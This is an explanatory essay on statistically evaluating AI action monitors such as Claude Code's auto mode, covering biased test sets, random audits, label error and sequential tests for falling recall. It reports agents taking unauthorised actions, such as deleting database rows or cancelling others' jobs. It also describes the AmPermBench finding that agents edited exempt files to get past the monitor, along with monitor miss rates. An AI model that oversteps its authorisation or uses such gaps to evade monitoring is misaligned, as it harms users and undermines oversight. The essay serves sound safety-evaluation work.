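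Nobody knows the overlap in advance. *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies* (McCray, Titman and colleagues, 2017) describes a study of whether an additional scan would raise the detection of pancreatic cancer from 81% to 90%. The study needed between 186 and 598 patients, depending on the overlap, so the researchers planned to recalculate the sample size partway through. After 187 patients, 82 of whom had cancer, the tests with and without the scan disagreed on six of the cancers. Each had found three that the other missed, so there was no sign yet that the scan improved detection.

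Apollo's retest of Anthropic's improved monitor was also a paired comparison. With 100 attacks, the estimated six gains and two losses would give a mid-p value of 0.18. With 200 attacks and the same proportions, it would be 0.049, just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

### People against the monitor

In August, Anthropic reported a paired comparison of the monitor with human reviewers in a study of 1,053 paid testers. The testers had signed up for a coding study through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a dangerous command, which never ran.

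| | Monitor caught it | Monitor missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester caught it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester missed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The tester and the monitor disagreed on 806 commands, and the monitor was right on 800 of them. McNemar's formula gives a *z* of about 28, and the exact p-value is below 10⁻²⁰⁰. The monitor's advantage is 75 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 73 to 78. A gap this wide would have been just as convincing if the tester and the monitor had judged separate samples of commands.

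The testers would have added little as a second check. Together, the monitor and the testers would have stopped 943 commands and missed 110, raising recall from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These calculations treat the 1,053 commands as independent, but Anthropic doesn't report how many distinct commands there were. If there were only 20, for instance, and the monitor always gave the same verdict on the same command, its 89% would be roughly equivalent to catching 18 of 20, with an exact interval from 68% to 99%. The monitor would still be well ahead of the testers, but its recall would be much less certain than if all 1,053 commands were independent.

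The test setting is a larger source of uncertainty. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't damage anything of theirs, and developers protecting their own files might look more carefully. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual.

They also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. The 13.6% therefore depends on when the dangerous requests appeared, and longer sessions would probably have lowered it. The figure measures routine clicking more than deliberate review, and Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

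The commands were clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the monitor than many real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the monitor had misjudged what the user had agreed to, and an obviously destructive command inserted into an unrelated task hardly tests that judgment.

Finally, every command in the comparison was one that should have been stopped, so the study can't show how often the testers or the monitor would have stopped a harmless one. A program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March makes it unlikely that the monitor did well just by blocking a lot, but Anthropic has changed the monitor since then. A full comparison would have given the testers and the monitor the same mix of harmful and harmless actions, and measured how often each missed a harmful action or stopped a harmless one.

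Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment and involves real work, but it is weaker evidence. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more minor incidents in auto mode, the percentage of flagged sessions with serious harm would be lower in that mode even if the monitor prevented nothing.

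## Do a monitor's test cases resemble the actions it will meet?

The 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's test set were all either refused by an employee or flagged by someone later, so the set excludes risky actions that nobody noticed. The 17% miss rate therefore estimates how often the monitor misses risky actions that people notice, and the monitor may well do worse on the rest.

In Anthropic's August experiment, the monitor blocked 137 of the 143 dangerous commands that testers refused (96%), but only 800 of the 910 that testers approved (88%). A test set built from the refused commands alone would have shown a miss rate of 4%, when the rate across all 1,053 commands was 11%. If the commands were independent, chance would produce a gap this large between the two groups less than 1% of the time. All of these commands were clearly dangerous, so the gap could be wider for subtler actions.

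GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* makes the same point about a monitor that OpenAI uses to review its internal agents' work after the fact. OpenAI reports that the monitor flags every transcript that employees independently flagged, but 100% recall on those transcripts means little if employees catch only the obvious cases.

Collecting more actions in the same way would not remove the bias toward actions that people notice. With 900 misses out of 5,200, the 95% interval for the miss rate would shrink from 8–30% to about 16–18%, but it would still apply only to those actions. An estimate's average squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias, and more cases reduce only the variance.

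Even a large sample can give badly wrong estimates if it isn't chosen at random. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* examines surveys that estimated how many adults in India had received a first vaccine dose in 2021. One survey typically had 25,000 respondents, not chosen at random, and its estimates had an average error of 37%. A designed survey of about 2,700 people had an average error of 14%. A random sample of 25,000 people would have had a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points.

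### Verification bias

Medical researchers call a version of this problem *verification bias*. Doctors usually order a definitive test, such as a biopsy, only after a screening test comes back abnormal, so they learn little about how many people with normal results have the disease. Begg and Greenes published a standard correction in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate the bias with 500 imaginary patients.

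| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans, so the data leave out most of the cancers the scan missed. The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, cancer is as common in those who had no biopsy as in those who did. Under this assumption, the scan detected about 67 of 117 cancers, a recall of 57%. The false-alarm rate falls from 42% to 9%, because most healthy patients had normal scans and no biopsy.

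The correction works only if the scan result alone determined who had a biopsy. If doctors chose the 40 patients with normal scans because of other symptoms, cancer was probably more common among them than among the other 360, which would make the corrected recall too low. A developer would make the same mistake by reviewing only the unflagged actions that had drawn complaints and treating them as typical of all unflagged actions.

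*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a related bias, in which people who screen positive get a more accurate definitive test than people who screen negative. This makes the screening test's recall look higher, and its false alarm rate lower, than they really are. A developer would introduce the same bias into a monitor's evaluation by having experts study every blocked action but assuming that allowed actions were harmless unless something visibly went wrong.

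### Auditing what the monitor let through

The remedy is to check a random sample of the negative results. In medicine this means giving biopsies to people with no sign of disease, which can harm them. This is much easier with a monitor, because auditors can read the logs of actions it didn't flag without harming anyone.

Suppose a monitor judges 10,000 actions and flags 100 of them. Reviewers check every flag and find that 80 of the actions were risky. They also check a random 500 of the 9,900 unflagged actions and find one risky action. At that rate, the monitor missed about 20 risky actions, so it caught 80 of an estimated 100, a recall of about 80%.

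That estimate depends on a single action. The exact 95% interval for one in 500 is about 0.005% to 1.1%, so the monitor could have missed between one action and about 110. Its recall could be as high as 99% or as low as 42%. The next table shows what other audit results would have implied.

| Risky actions found in the audit of 500 | Estimated misses | Estimated recall | 95% interval for recall |
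|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 52% to 100% |
| 1 | 20 | 80% | 42% to 99% |
| 2 | 40 | 67% | 36% to 94% |
| 3 | 59 | 57% | 32% to 87% |

Cronin and Vickers found a published example of this fragility. A study of self-collected swabs for detecting cervical cancer reported a recall of 100% after correcting for verification bias. The study had found no missed cases, and finding one would have lowered the estimate to 70%. Cronin and Vickers doubt that any correction can work when the number of missed cases found is zero.

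A larger audit helps mainly by finding more misses. If reviewers checked 2,500 unflagged actions and found five risky ones, the estimate would still be 80%, but the interval would narrow to about 63–93%. Reviewers would find the misses faster if they oversampled suspicious actions.

Pinterest has run an audit of this kind every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain that user reports were not enough, partly because people don't report forbidden content they went looking for. The system samples from everything users saw that day, favoring widely viewed and suspicious items. Items with low risk scores are less likely to be drawn, but they always can be. The system's estimates correlate only weakly with the number of confirmed user reports, so the reports alone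 would have been a poor guide to how much forbidden content people were seeing.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports an extreme case from generated test conversations with an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic gate meant to catch failures flagged none of the 100 conversations in one batch. People who reviewed the whole batch confirmed 23 distinct defects, so the gate's recall was zero, with an interval reaching up to 14%. A reviewer who read only flagged conversations would have found none of these defects.

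However, this is weak evidence about language models as monitors, because nobody had connected the gate to the model that judged the quality of each conversation. The gate reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. In a set of 220 conversations, the model noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate flagged none of them.

### The same monitor on harder cases

Even a perfect audit measures a monitor's recall on only one stream of work, and the same monitor can do much worse on another. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) presents a stress test of auto mode called AmPermBench. Its 128 prompts ask Claude Code to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The prompts vary in how precisely they state the request, how many items it could cover and how much damage a mistake could do.

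For each prompt, a fixed rule determines what the user has authorized. For example, "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" authorizes the agent to cancel the user's own job for that ticket, but not a colleague's job with a nearly identical name. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something.

| | Unsafe actions blocked | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked | Safe actions allowed | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
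|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the monitor (160) | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| File edits that skipped it (93) | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |
| All actions (253) | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The 95% interval for the overall miss rate is 74% to 87%. The false-alarm rate is somewhat inflated because the agent retried blocked commands and each retry counted again.

The file edits raise the miss rate because auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without a check, on the grounds that users can review those edits later. AmPermBench kept its lists of jobs and of stored files inside the project. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the list instead, and the test counted that as a deletion. Some real projects control live systems through such files, but many don't, so the 81% depends heavily on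 this design choice. The 70% is a better measure of the monitor itself and a fairer comparison with Anthropic's 17%, which appears to cover only actions that the monitor judged.

Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% because the two tests used different kinds of work. Anthropic collected cases in which an agent accidentally overstepped during ordinary tasks, while AmPermBench deliberately puts forbidden targets right next to permitted ones. This explanation is convincing, partly because luck can't account for the gap: the interval for Anthropic's figure ends at 30%. It also has a plausible mechanism, since the monitor doesn't receive the outputs of the agent's tools and so often can't determine who owns a job or a branch.

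A miss rate is an average over kinds of risky action, weighted by how common each kind is in the test. In AmPermBench, the monitor and the exemption for file edits together let through 93% of the unsafe actions when the task was to remove stored files, but 53% when it was to cancel jobs. Without the stored-file prompts, the overall miss rate would be 64% instead of 81%. Nobody has published how common each kind is in real work. If a fifth of a company's risky actions resembled AmPermBench's and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, with miss rates of 70% and 17% respectively, the monitor would miss about 28% overall.

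Published miss rates therefore vary widely from test to test, even for one product.

| Monitor | Test cases | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March | Real overeager actions | 17% |
| Claude Code, March | Synthetic data exfiltration | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, April | AmPermBench, actions judged by the monitor | 70% |
| Claude Code, August | Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 11% |
| Codex | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
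| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections, three types | 0.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections, all types | 9.8% |

The last two rows come from Trębacz and colleagues, who report the 0.7% miss rate in their main results and the 9.8% in a footnote. The rate was 14 times as high when they added attacks that delete or tamper with data. They say the monitor missed cases mainly because the cases weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed with its judgment. If so, some of these "misses" were correct decisions about mislabeled cases.

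The table also can't show whether OpenAI's monitor is better than Anthropic's at stopping overeager actions, because the companies used different test cases and either set could be easier. OpenAI used synthetic cases because its internal traffic contained too few dangerous ones, while Anthropic used real cases that employees had noticed. GovAI recommends that companies make synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they worry about and report what share of their agents' output the monitor covers. AmPermBench's file edits show why that share matters.

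### When the labels are wrong

All of these rates depend on correctly labeling which actions were risky. In AmPermBench, a language model, Claude Opus, did the labeling and was given the list of authorized items. A person independently labeled 50 of the actions and agreed with the model on 44.

Ji and colleagues also report a *Cohen's kappa* of 0.82, which is almost perfect on a common scale. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, using the same formula as the Heidke skill score. A kappa of 0.82 somewhat overstates how well the judges agreed on safety, because kappa can't exceed about 0.76 when two judges sort 50 actions into safe and unsafe and agree on 44. The published value fits a calculation with four categories that combine safe or unsafe with allowed or blocked. Such a calculation also counts agreement on whether auto mode blocked an action, which is a matter of record.

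Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the overall miss rate from 81.0% to 79.6%. But the person checked only a fifth of the actions, and at the same rate would have disputed about 30 of the 253 labels after checking them all. If all 30 were safe actions wrongly counted as misses, the miss rate would be 76% (85 / 112). The main finding therefore holds under a much harsher assumption than the published one. All six disputes concerned file edits, so they give little reason to doubt the 70%.

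Unsafe actions made up more than half of that test. Wrong labels distort measured recall much more when risky actions are rare. Suppose ten of 10,000 actions are risky and a monitor catches eight of them. A reviewer labels all ten correctly but also labels 0.1% of the harmless actions, about ten, as risky. The monitor rightly allowed these harmless actions, but each now counts as a miss, so measured recall is 8 / 20, or 40%, instead of the true 80%. The measured false-alarm rate hardly changes, because ten is a tiny share of the harmless actions.

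The error can also make the monitor look better than it is. If the reviewer is a language model with the same blind spots as the monitor, it will miss the same two risky actions, and measured recall will be 100%.

Knowing the reviewer's error rates makes it possible to correct a measured rate. If the reviewer has recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, and labels a share *m* of all cases as risky, then

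true share = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

This is the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models used as judges, with *r* and *f* estimated from cases that people have labeled. Suppose a model flags 2% of sessions for misconduct and has a recall of 90%. In a test on 200 harmless sessions, it wrongly flags two. This puts *f* at 1% and the corrected share at 1.1%, but the exact interval for *f* runs from 0.1% to 3.6%. If *f* is 0.1%, the corrected share is 2.1%, and if *f* is 2% or more, the true share could be zero.

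*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when *r* − *f* is small. That difference is the reviewer's Peirce score, so the correction is unstable when the reviewer has little skill. The gate in the coffee-ordering system flagged nothing, good or bad, so *r* and *f* were both zero and the formula gives zero divided by zero.

Dobi and colleagues use the correction only when false alarms make up roughly a tenth or more of the measured rate. They put more effort into preventing false alarms, which can easily outnumber real violations when violations are rare. When the measured rate jumps, they relabel the same items and have experts check the ones that influence the result most.

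Expert checks can be wrong too. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a paper on AI that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis, cites a study of people who lived with someone who had the disease. The routine laboratory test found only 7 of the 23 cases present at the start. More than 30% of the people with a negative routine test and a high-risk AI score later turned out to have the disease. A study that used the routine test as its standard would have counted them as false alarms.

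Consent is probably the hardest thing to label in Anthropic's 52 actions, since most of the misses that Anthropic examined depended on whether the user had agreed to the action. If the user had in fact authorized three of the nine missed actions, the miss rate would be 12% (6 / 49) instead of 17% (9 / 52).

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. It presents this as evidence that auto mode prevents harm, but selection and labeling problems affect the comparison.

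Users care about harm across all sessions, including unflagged ones. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63, then 6.3% of flagged sessions would involve serious harm. If they flagged 2,625 auto-mode sessions, again including all 63, the share would be 2.4%. These are the published figures, yet in this example auto mode made no difference to how often serious harm occurred. Auto mode lets agents work for longer, which could lead to more flags per session, although longer sessions also leave more room for serious harm. Anthropic doesn't report how often the safety systems flagged sessions in each mode.

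Anthropic's advice may also have influenced which mode users chose. In March it told users that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice would have done their most dangerous work with manual approval. The comparison counts harm about as severe as deleting rows from a live database, so manual sessions could contain more of that harm even if the two modes were equally safe for the same task.

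Chance is a smaller worry. Anthropic gives no session counts, but about 210 flagged sessions in each mode would make the gap significant at the 5% level. Anthropic also reports that the gap held at every severity level it tested, but these results are not independent if each level is a different cutoff on the same scores.

The language model that graded the harm also graded how explicitly the user had asked for it. With manual approval, the user may have clicked "approve" on the harmful action itself, and Anthropic doesn't explain how the grader treated that click. If the grader didn't count it as an explicit request, the 6.3% includes harm that users approved, which is reasonable if they approved by reflex. If the grader sometimes counted it as a request, the 6.3% is too low. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and those users may differ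 from others.

Assigning the mode at random would remove the effect of users' choices, and grading a random sample of all sessions would remove the effect of flagging. But if one session in 10,000 under manual approval involved serious harm, and auto mode reduced that rate by the same proportion as in the published figures, a test with 80% power would need about 280,000 sessions in each mode. A language model could grade that many, but if it wrongly reported serious harm in 0.1% of harmless sessions, it would produce about ten false cases for every real one under manual approval. People would have to check each reported case for the comparison to be informative.

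## How can a record be judged fairly while it is still growing?

The tests so far apply to finished records, but most records keep growing while people examine them. A forecaster may add a prediction every week, and a deployed monitor may classify thousands of actions a day. Even a record with no hidden failures can mislead if someone can change the rules along the way or stop counting when the results look good.

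### What to settle before the first prediction

Suppose the invented forecaster's next predictions are about interest rates. The tester should write down five things in advance.

| To settle | Too loose | Firm enough |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "Rates will come down" | The central bank's main rate will be lower than it is today |
| Deadline | "Soon" | 31 March |
| Who decides | The forecaster | A named outsider, using the bank's website |
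| Which cases count | Those worth publishing | All the numbered predictions on a public list |
| Baseline | Whatever seems fair afterwards | How often the rate fell over a quarter in the past ten years |

Naming a judge matters even for events that sound clear. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that the betting site Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially. An automated system that decided outcomes by searching the web made mistakes on 1% to 5% of questions.

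The forecaster then registers each prediction somewhere that records the time. A forecaster who needs secrecy can publish a *hash*, a short code that anyone can recompute from the prediction's text once the text is revealed. A time stamp proves only that the prediction came before the event. Someone could register hashes of 40 predictions and reveal only the ten that came true, so the public list must also show how many predictions there are.

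The tester should score each prediction at its deadline, even if the answer is known sooner. Suppose a forecaster says in January that each of ten events will happen by the end of the year. Each has an even chance of happening, with every month equally likely. By the end of June, two or three will probably have happened and none can have failed yet, so a running count of settled predictions would show a perfect record.

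### Why tests on past events leak the answers

Waiting for deadlines is slow, so developers of AI forecasters often use a *backtest*. They ask a model to predict events with known outcomes as if from an earlier date. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways the answers can leak into such a test.

The choice of questions can reveal the answers. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model given this question in a 2025 backtest can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026. In one published set of questions, at least 3.8% had been settled early in this way, and in another at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason. Questions that developers write afterwards from news reports also tend to favor things that happened, because news reports do. On one such set, even weak classifiers got over 80% of the yes-or-no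 questions right.

Search tools also leak information about later events, because a search engine trained on those events ranks even the old pages. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

A model's training data may also include the events being predicted. Developers publish a *cutoff date* for this data, but the data may cover later events, so the model's release date is a safer limit. For example, a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 replied that it had no knowledge of any meeting that year between Presidents Biden and Xi. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October.

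A little leakage can greatly reduce a model's measured error. Suppose a model without leakage would give 60% to an event that happened, for a squared error of 0.16. If partial leakage of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, the error falls by three-quarters, to 0.04. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) derives this result in general.

The usual check for leakage is whether a model does better on questions settled before its cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can't separate leakage from recency, the legitimate advantage of knowing more about the period just before the cutoff. They scored five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so that none could have seen the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older of these questions.

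They propose looking for a sudden jump in accuracy at the cutoff, because knowledge gained without leakage should fade gradually. They also compare the model with a similar one that could not have seen the answers. With these methods, they found no significant leakage in five models that had looked suspicious. Paleka and colleagues likewise say they have no proof that leakage inflated the published claims they examined. A backtest can therefore be useful for choosing between methods, but live questions give much stronger evidence of skill. Tests of monitors need the same caution, because a language model may have seen public test cases during training.

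### Why stopping when ahead inflates false positives

A tester who computes a p-value after every few predictions in a growing record, and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05, has many chances to get a significant result by luck. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how quickly this risk grows with repeated testing. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the standard figures for comparing two equally good treatments at evenly spaced intervals.

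| Number of looks, each at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

The chance of a false positive here is 14%, rather than the 23% that five independent tests would give, because each look reuses the data from earlier ones. The chance grows with each further look, and a tester who never stops looking will eventually find a significant difference between identical treatments.

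Repeated checking also produces more false positives with yes-or-no predictions. Someone who guesses by coin flip and checks after every prediction has about a 10% chance of reaching a one-sided p-value below 0.05 within the first 20. If they check only once, after the twentieth, the chance is 2%.

Analyzing results while a trial was still running was common in medicine. Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that researchers had done this in 33. Of the 38 trials whose researchers answered a question about stopping early, 22 had no rule for it.

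One remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and make each test stricter. To keep the overall false-positive risk at 5%, Pocock's method requires a p-value below about 0.016 at each of five looks, or 0.011 at each of ten. In Pocock's example, a lymphoma trial, tumors shrank in 31 of 59 patients on three drugs and 23 of 67 on two. The p-value at the fifth and last look was about 0.04, which missed the 0.016 threshold but would have been significant if only one test had been planned.

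This protection reduces power somewhat. Skovlund (1998), in *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials*, found that five looks with Pocock's method reduced power from 80% to 72% unless the trial recruited more patients. O'Brien and Fleming's method loses almost no power. It requires very strong evidence at the first looks and leaves most of the 5% false-positive risk for the last, where the p-value must be below about 0.042. Both methods suit a trial with a planned end, which a forecaster's newsletter or a deployed monitor doesn't have.

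### Evidence that anyone can check at any time

The statistician Abraham Wald published a different kind of test in 1945, the *sequential probability ratio test*. It uses the likelihood ratio from the section on luck, updated after every prediction:

1. The tester chooses a baseline accuracy, such as 50%, and an alternative that would count as skill, such as 80%.
2. The evidence starts at 1.
3. Each hit multiplies it by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, because a hit is 1.6 times as likely with skill as without.
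4. Each miss multiplies it by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.
5. If the evidence reaches 20, the tester concludes that the forecaster beats the baseline.

The table tracks a record of nine hits and one miss, with the miss on the fourth prediction. In the last column, the same record is tested against a baseline of 80% and an alternative of 90%, so each hit multiplies the evidence by 1.125 and each miss by 0.5.

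| Prediction | Result | Evidence, 50% against 80% | Evidence, 80% against 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hit | 1.6 | 1.13 |
| 2 | Hit | 2.6 | 1.27 |
| 3 | Hit | 4.1 | 1.42 |
| 4 | Miss | 1.6 | 0.71 |
| 5 | Hit | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| 6 | Hit | 4.2 | 0.90 |
| 7 | Hit | 6.7 | 1.01 |
| 8 | Hit | 10.7 | 1.14 |
| 9 | Hit | 17.2 | 1.28 |
| 10 | Hit | 27.5 | 1.44 |

The record passes the first test on the tenth prediction. It would have passed on the seventh if its one miss had come later. Against the harder baseline, the record gives almost no evidence of skill, and even a perfect record would need 26 predictions to reach 20.

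The threshold is 20 because a forecaster who is only guessing has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching it, however often anyone looks. To see why, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and stakes 60% of their money on each prediction at even odds. A hit turns each dollar into $1.60 and a miss turns it into $0.40, so the gambler's money always equals the evidence. If the forecaster is guessing, those two outcomes are equally likely and average $1, so the game is fair. If the gambler had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, they could plan to stop there and finish with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game where nobody can go into debt. This limit is *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville called the theorem of gamblers' ruin, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022).

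Statisticians call a number like this an *e-value*. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define it as any measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when there is no skill. The threshold is 1 / 0.05, or 20, for a 5% test and 1 / 0.01, or 100, for a 1% test.

E-values also let a second tester continue where the first stopped. If the first tester's predictions give an e-value of 5, the second can look at that result, decide to collect more predictions, and multiply 5 by the e-value from the new ones. If the new e-value is 4, the total is 20. The second tester can also choose a new alternative hypothesis, as long as they do so before the new outcomes are known.

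### How many predictions a running test saves

Wald's test also has a lower limit, at which the tester stops looking for skill. For a 5% risk of a false positive and 80% power, Wald's approximate limits are 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 and 0.20 / 0.95 = 0.21. If the forecaster's true accuracy is 80%, the test needs about ten predictions on average under Wald's approximation, compared with 15 under the formula for a test of fixed size. Exact calculations give somewhat higher numbers for both.

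| Test of 50% against 80% | False positives | Power | Predictions needed at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size, at least 13 of 18 correct | 4.8% | 87% | 18 |
| Wald, limits of 16 and 0.21 | 4.9% | 86% | 11 on average |
| Upper limit of 20, no lower limit | 5% at most | 100% eventually | 17 on average |

Wald's test needs about seven fewer predictions, with nearly the same error rates. Some runs take longer than 18 predictions, but runs end early when the forecaster clearly succeeds or clearly fails, and a coin-flipper's test ends after about eight predictions on average. Most of the reduction disappears without a lower limit, because the tester never gives up on a forecaster who starts badly.

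The saving is greater when the skill is harder to detect. Ramdas and Wang compare a fair coin with one that lands heads 60% of the time, allowing a 5% risk of each kind of error. A fixed test needs 280 tosses, while a running test needs about 139 on average when the coin is biased.

### What the running test assumes

The tester must choose the alternative before seeing the outcomes. After nine hits in ten, a tester could pick 90% as the alternative because it fits best, and report evidence of 40 instead of 27, but the guarantee would not hold for the 40.

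Setting the alternative too high can also hide real skill. If the alternative is 80% accuracy, each miss cancels about two hits, so the evidence for a forecaster whose true accuracy is below about 66% will usually shrink as the record grows. Someone who is right 60% of the time does better than a coin flip but would probably never pass.

The tester can hedge by splitting the starting dollar between two alternatives. With half on a 60% hit rate and half on 80%, nine hits and one miss turn the dollar into about $16, so the record no longer passes. The benefit of hedging is that a forecaster with modest skill will eventually pass.

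The baseline must also be right for each prediction, given everything known when the forecaster made it. If questions have different baselines, the tester uses a different multiplier for each. Predictions that depend on the same fact, like the Australian pundits' four about an election date, should count as one.

Finally, every registered prediction has to count. In the test of 50% against 80%, leaving out one miss multiplies the evidence for 80% by 2.5.

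### Testing a monitor for falling recall

A monitor can get worse without anyone changing it, for example because agents begin to take new kinds of risky action. To notice this, the developer needs a log that someone can analyze later. For each action, it should contain:

- the time, the exact input the monitor received, and its verdict and any numerical score at each stage
- the versions of the monitor's model, prompt, rules and threshold, and of the agent
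- whether the action skipped the monitor, and under which rule
- any later label, who assigned it, and how the action came to be chosen for labeling

The last item is what allows the developer to use the results of random audits without mixing them up with complaints.

Recall is hard to judge from unlabeled logs. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block, and calls this evidence that the monitor is doing real work. But false alarms alone could explain that figure, since at March's rate they would affect about 11% of sessions with 30 checked actions. A fall in recall would also be hard to see. If one action in 1,000 is risky, a drop in recall from 83% to 50% would lower the share of blocked actions only from 0.48% to 0.45%.

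Changes in the actions are also a poor substitute for labels. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that engineers often watch for such changes, even though the changes correlate only weakly with losses in performance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends testing separately for changes in the cases and for worse performance.

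*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a simple rule that raises an alarm when performance on labeled cases falls a set margin below its original level. With few positive cases, this rule causes frequent false alarms. Suppose a monitor's recall stays at 83%, the developer labels ten risky actions a month, and the margin is ten points. The monitor will catch seven or fewer in about 23% of months, triggering the alarm each time, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 96%.

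A running test can allow for chance while checking whether a monitor's recall has fallen, for example from a baseline of 83% to 70%. Each missed risky action multiplies the evidence of a decline by 0.30 / 0.17, or about 1.76, and each caught one multiplies it by 0.70 / 0.83, or about 0.84. If recall is 70% from the start, the evidence reaches 20 times its starting value after roughly 60 risky actions on average, which takes six months at ten a month. Planting known risky actions in a safe copy of the environment would be faster, although they may be easier to catch than real ones.

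The 83% baseline came from only 52 actions, so the true figure could have been 70% all along. In that case, an alarm would reveal an old weakness rather than a decline. Testing against a requirement, such as a recall of at least 80%, is safer. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) similarly builds a tolerance into its test, raising an alarm only when a model's running error exceeds its normal level by more than a set amount.

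A long good record can also delay the alarm. After 100 positives at 83% recall, the evidence of a decline will typically have shrunk to about 0.01. If recall then dropped to 70%, the test would need about 150 more positives to reach 20. The *CUSUM* chart, which E. S. Page introduced for factory quality control in 1954, solves this by resetting the evidence to 1 whenever it falls below 1. But false alarms then become certain in the long run, because after each reset the evidence has another chance to reach the threshold by luck. The developer can make them rarer by raising the threshold. A threshold of 1,000 keeps them at least 1,000 positives apart on average, but detecting the drop to 70% then takes more than 100 positives.

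### When the old record no longer describes the monitor

A small change can turn a monitor into a different predictor. The prompts for the two stages of Claude Code's monitor differ only in their final instruction, yet adding the second stage greatly reduced false alarms and raised the miss rate. When Anthropic included the agent's prose and tool outputs in the monitor's input, the monitor did worse on the overeager actions. Removing the user's messages from the input gave the lowest miss rate, but the monitor then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

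By August, Anthropic had given the monitor information about whether a code repository is public and contains unsaved work. It had also added rules about sensitive data and made some kinds of action impossible to approve in auto mode. The March miss rates of 17% and 5.7% therefore describe an earlier monitor. Even in March, they may not have applied to every user's monitor, because users can edit the lists of what it trusts, blocks and allows.

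The actions the monitor judges have also changed. Since auto mode became the default, they have included work done for people who never chose that mode, and whose projects and habits may differ from those of people who did.

How much of an old record remains useful depends on what changed.

| Change | What the developer can do with the old cases |
|---|---|
| Alarm threshold | Recalculate the verdicts from the logged scores |
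| Prompt, rules or underlying model | Run the new version on the saved inputs and compare the two versions case by case |
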